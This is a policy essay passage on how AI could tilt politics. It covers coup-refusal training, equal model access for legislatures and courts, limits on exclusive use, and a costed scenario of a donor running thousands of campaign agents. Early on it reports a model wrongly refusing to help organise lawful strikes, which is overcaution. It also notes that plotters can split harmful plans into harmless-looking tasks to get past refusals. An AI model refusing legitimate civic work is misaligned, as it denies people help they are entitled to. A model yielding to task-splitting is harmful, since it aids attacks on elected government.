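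A plotter could divide the plan into tasks that each look harmless, or use a model without this training. Governments are a particular concern, since they control armies. Anthropic's policy allows it to adapt its restrictions for some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate, so independent testers should check that the government versions still refuse. Models with this training will occasionally refuse by mistake. For example, a model might refuse to help a movement organise strikes against a president who has cancelled an election, because it misreads the strikes as an attempt to overthrow the government.

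Such refusals do nothing about the warehouse company's lobbying, which is legal and leaves the legislature in charge.

### The same model for legislatures and courts

Another rule would strengthen the people lobbyists try to influence. When a developer supplied a new model to large customers or to a government's executive branch, it would also have to supply the legislature, the courts, the regulators and the opposition parties. Anthropic has promised early access to US government testers, who work for the executive branch, which Congress is supposed to oversee. Under this rule, the research staff of both parties in Congress would get early access too.

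A legislator with three assistants could use the model to check a company's 60-page study of longer breaks before a vote, instead of relying on the company's summary. A judge's staff could use it to look for cases that neither the tenant nor the landlord had cited. Opposition parties may need public money to use the model well. Britain has paid for opposition parties' parliamentary work since 1975, on the grounds that ministers have the civil service to help them.

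Ordinary access would be cheap. Ten $200-a-month subscriptions for each of the 535 members of Congress would cost $12.8 million a year at the listed price. Giving many people a restricted cybersecurity model would be riskier, because one careless aide could leak what the model found. OpenAI already offers state election authorities and the makers of voting machines free access to cyber-defence models, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

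A developer could technically comply by supplying a slower or weaker version, so the institution would need the right to test what it received. Legislators might also become dependent on a company they regulate. They should pay for the service under a contract that bars the company from reading their drafts or cutting off their access. They should also keep an open-weight model as a backup.

### Limits on sole use

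A government could also limit how long anyone may keep a stronger model to themselves. If a developer finishes a better model every four months and may keep each one to itself for 30 days, it would be ahead of the public about a quarter of the time instead of permanently.

A deadline could force a developer to release a model before software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. It would also have to define what counts as a new model, since developers constantly produce slightly better versions for internal testing.

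A narrower rule avoids most of this. Under US law, a company's executives may know secrets about its business but may not trade its shares on them until the company publishes them. A developer could likewise keep a model private for as long as safety required, provided nobody used it for lobbying or campaigning until other people could use it too. The developer's own lobbyists would have to work with the public version, but they would lose very little that they have a good claim to.

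The same rule could cover governments. Intelligence agencies may need a model that nobody else has, but a president's re-election campaign doesn't. The Hatch Act of 1939 already restricts campaigning by most federal employees, though it exempts the president and vice-president.

Executives sometimes trade on secrets despite laws against it, and advice from a private model would be harder to trace than a sale of shares. An employee could read the model's analysis of a bill and repeat it to a lobbyist in conversation. Auditors could search the model's logs for political requests, but this would deter large projects more than single questions.

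### Speech, privacy and open weights

A US law limiting how much AI a campaign may buy would probably fail under *Buckley*, like other spending caps. Disclosure rules are more likely to survive, since the Supreme Court upheld them by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*. But the Court had earlier protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets, which is another reason to exempt small senders.

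A rule requiring equal terms falls somewhere between the two. In 1969, the Supreme Court let the government require broadcasters to air replies, partly because frequencies were scarce. Five years later, it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers. If judges regarded a model's answers as its developer's speech, they might compare the developer to a newspaper. A rule about price and availability would therefore be easier to defend than one about what a model may say.

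The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from banning campaign messages, but the ban can still silence people. An unknown challenger who can't afford staff may need a chatbot more than the incumbent does.

Enforcing any of these bans requires looking at what people do with AI. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. A developer that looked thoroughly for misuse during an election could learn both sides' plans. Regulators can avoid much of this intrusion by checking what leaves a campaign, such as bulk messages and payments, and looking at private drafts only with a court order.

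A public regulator may be biased too. Congress tried to prevent this at the Federal Election Commission by giving neither party more than three of the six seats and requiring four votes for major decisions. This makes it hard for one party to use the commission against the other, but it also means that three vacancies are enough to block major decisions. Letting rival campaigns sue directly would be a substitute for the regulator, though the side with more money would have better lawyers.

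Open-weight models weaken developers' bans most, because a campaign that OpenAI turns away can train a free model to talk to thousands of voters. But a duty to report spending and identify sponsors applies to the campaign whichever model it uses. Open weights also do little to weaken rules about exclusive access, because the other side can download the same model.

### A donor with 4,000 agents

Suppose a state passes the law on longer breaks, and the founder of the warehouse company pays for a ballot measure to repeal it. He spends $5 million on AI agents. At $0.58 an hour, Anthropic's estimate for coding on Opus 5.5, that would pay for about 4,000 agents working day and night for the last 90 days of the campaign. The union has $200,000, enough for about 160 agents.

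The contribution rules hardly affect him. The federal ban on corporate gifts applies to elections for federal office, and this vote has no candidates. In 1981, the Supreme Court struck down a limit on donations to ballot campaigns in Berkeley, California, because there was no candidate for a donor to corrupt. States can still require him to report his spending, and most do.

He begins by asking his agents for a strategy, which any of the developers would allow. Then he wants them to choose a message for each of three million voters and chat with those who reply. OpenAI forbids this for both candidates and ballot measures, whether a donor or an official campaign is doing it, so it could close his account. He could move to Anthropic, as long as the chatbot told voters it was an AI and he didn't hide that he was paying. He could also rent chips and run an open-weight model.

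If he wanted letters from invented warehouse workers, the hosted models' rules would forbid writing them. An open-weight model might write them anyway, but officials or journalists who tried to contact the workers would soon discover the fraud.

The table shows how the proposals would affect him if the state adopted all of them and extended equal terms to ballot campaigns.

| Rule | Effect on the founder | What he can still do |
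|---|---|---|
| In-kind contribution limits | None, because no candidate is involved | Spend as much as he likes |
| Equal terms | The union can use the same model at the same price | Buy 25 times as much of it |
| Disclosure | Voters learn who is paying for the messages | Send them openly, or risk a penalty by using a shell company |
| Developers' bans | OpenAI refuses the mass messages | Use another developer or an open-weight model |
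| Refusal to help with coups | None, because the campaign is lawful | Everything he planned |
| Access for public institutions | State analysts can check his claims about job losses | Repeat the claims anyway |
| Limits on sole use | None while he uses a model on public sale | Outspend the union |

Only the disclosure and equal-terms rules constrain the founder much, and he can obey both and still have 25 times as many agents as the union. Since the state can't cap his spending, it would have to narrow the gap by giving the union more agents. An access floor for registered ballot campaigns could provide each side with 1,000 agents for the same 90 days, at a cost of about $1.25 million a side. The state would have to fix the amount in advance, because the Supreme Court's Arizona ruling probably prevents it from raising the amount to match the founder's spending. With the floor, the founder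 would have 5,000 agents and the union 1,160, so his advantage would fall to about 4 to 1. That advantage would matter less if the union's first 1,000 agents were enough to check his claims and answer every voter who wrote to them.
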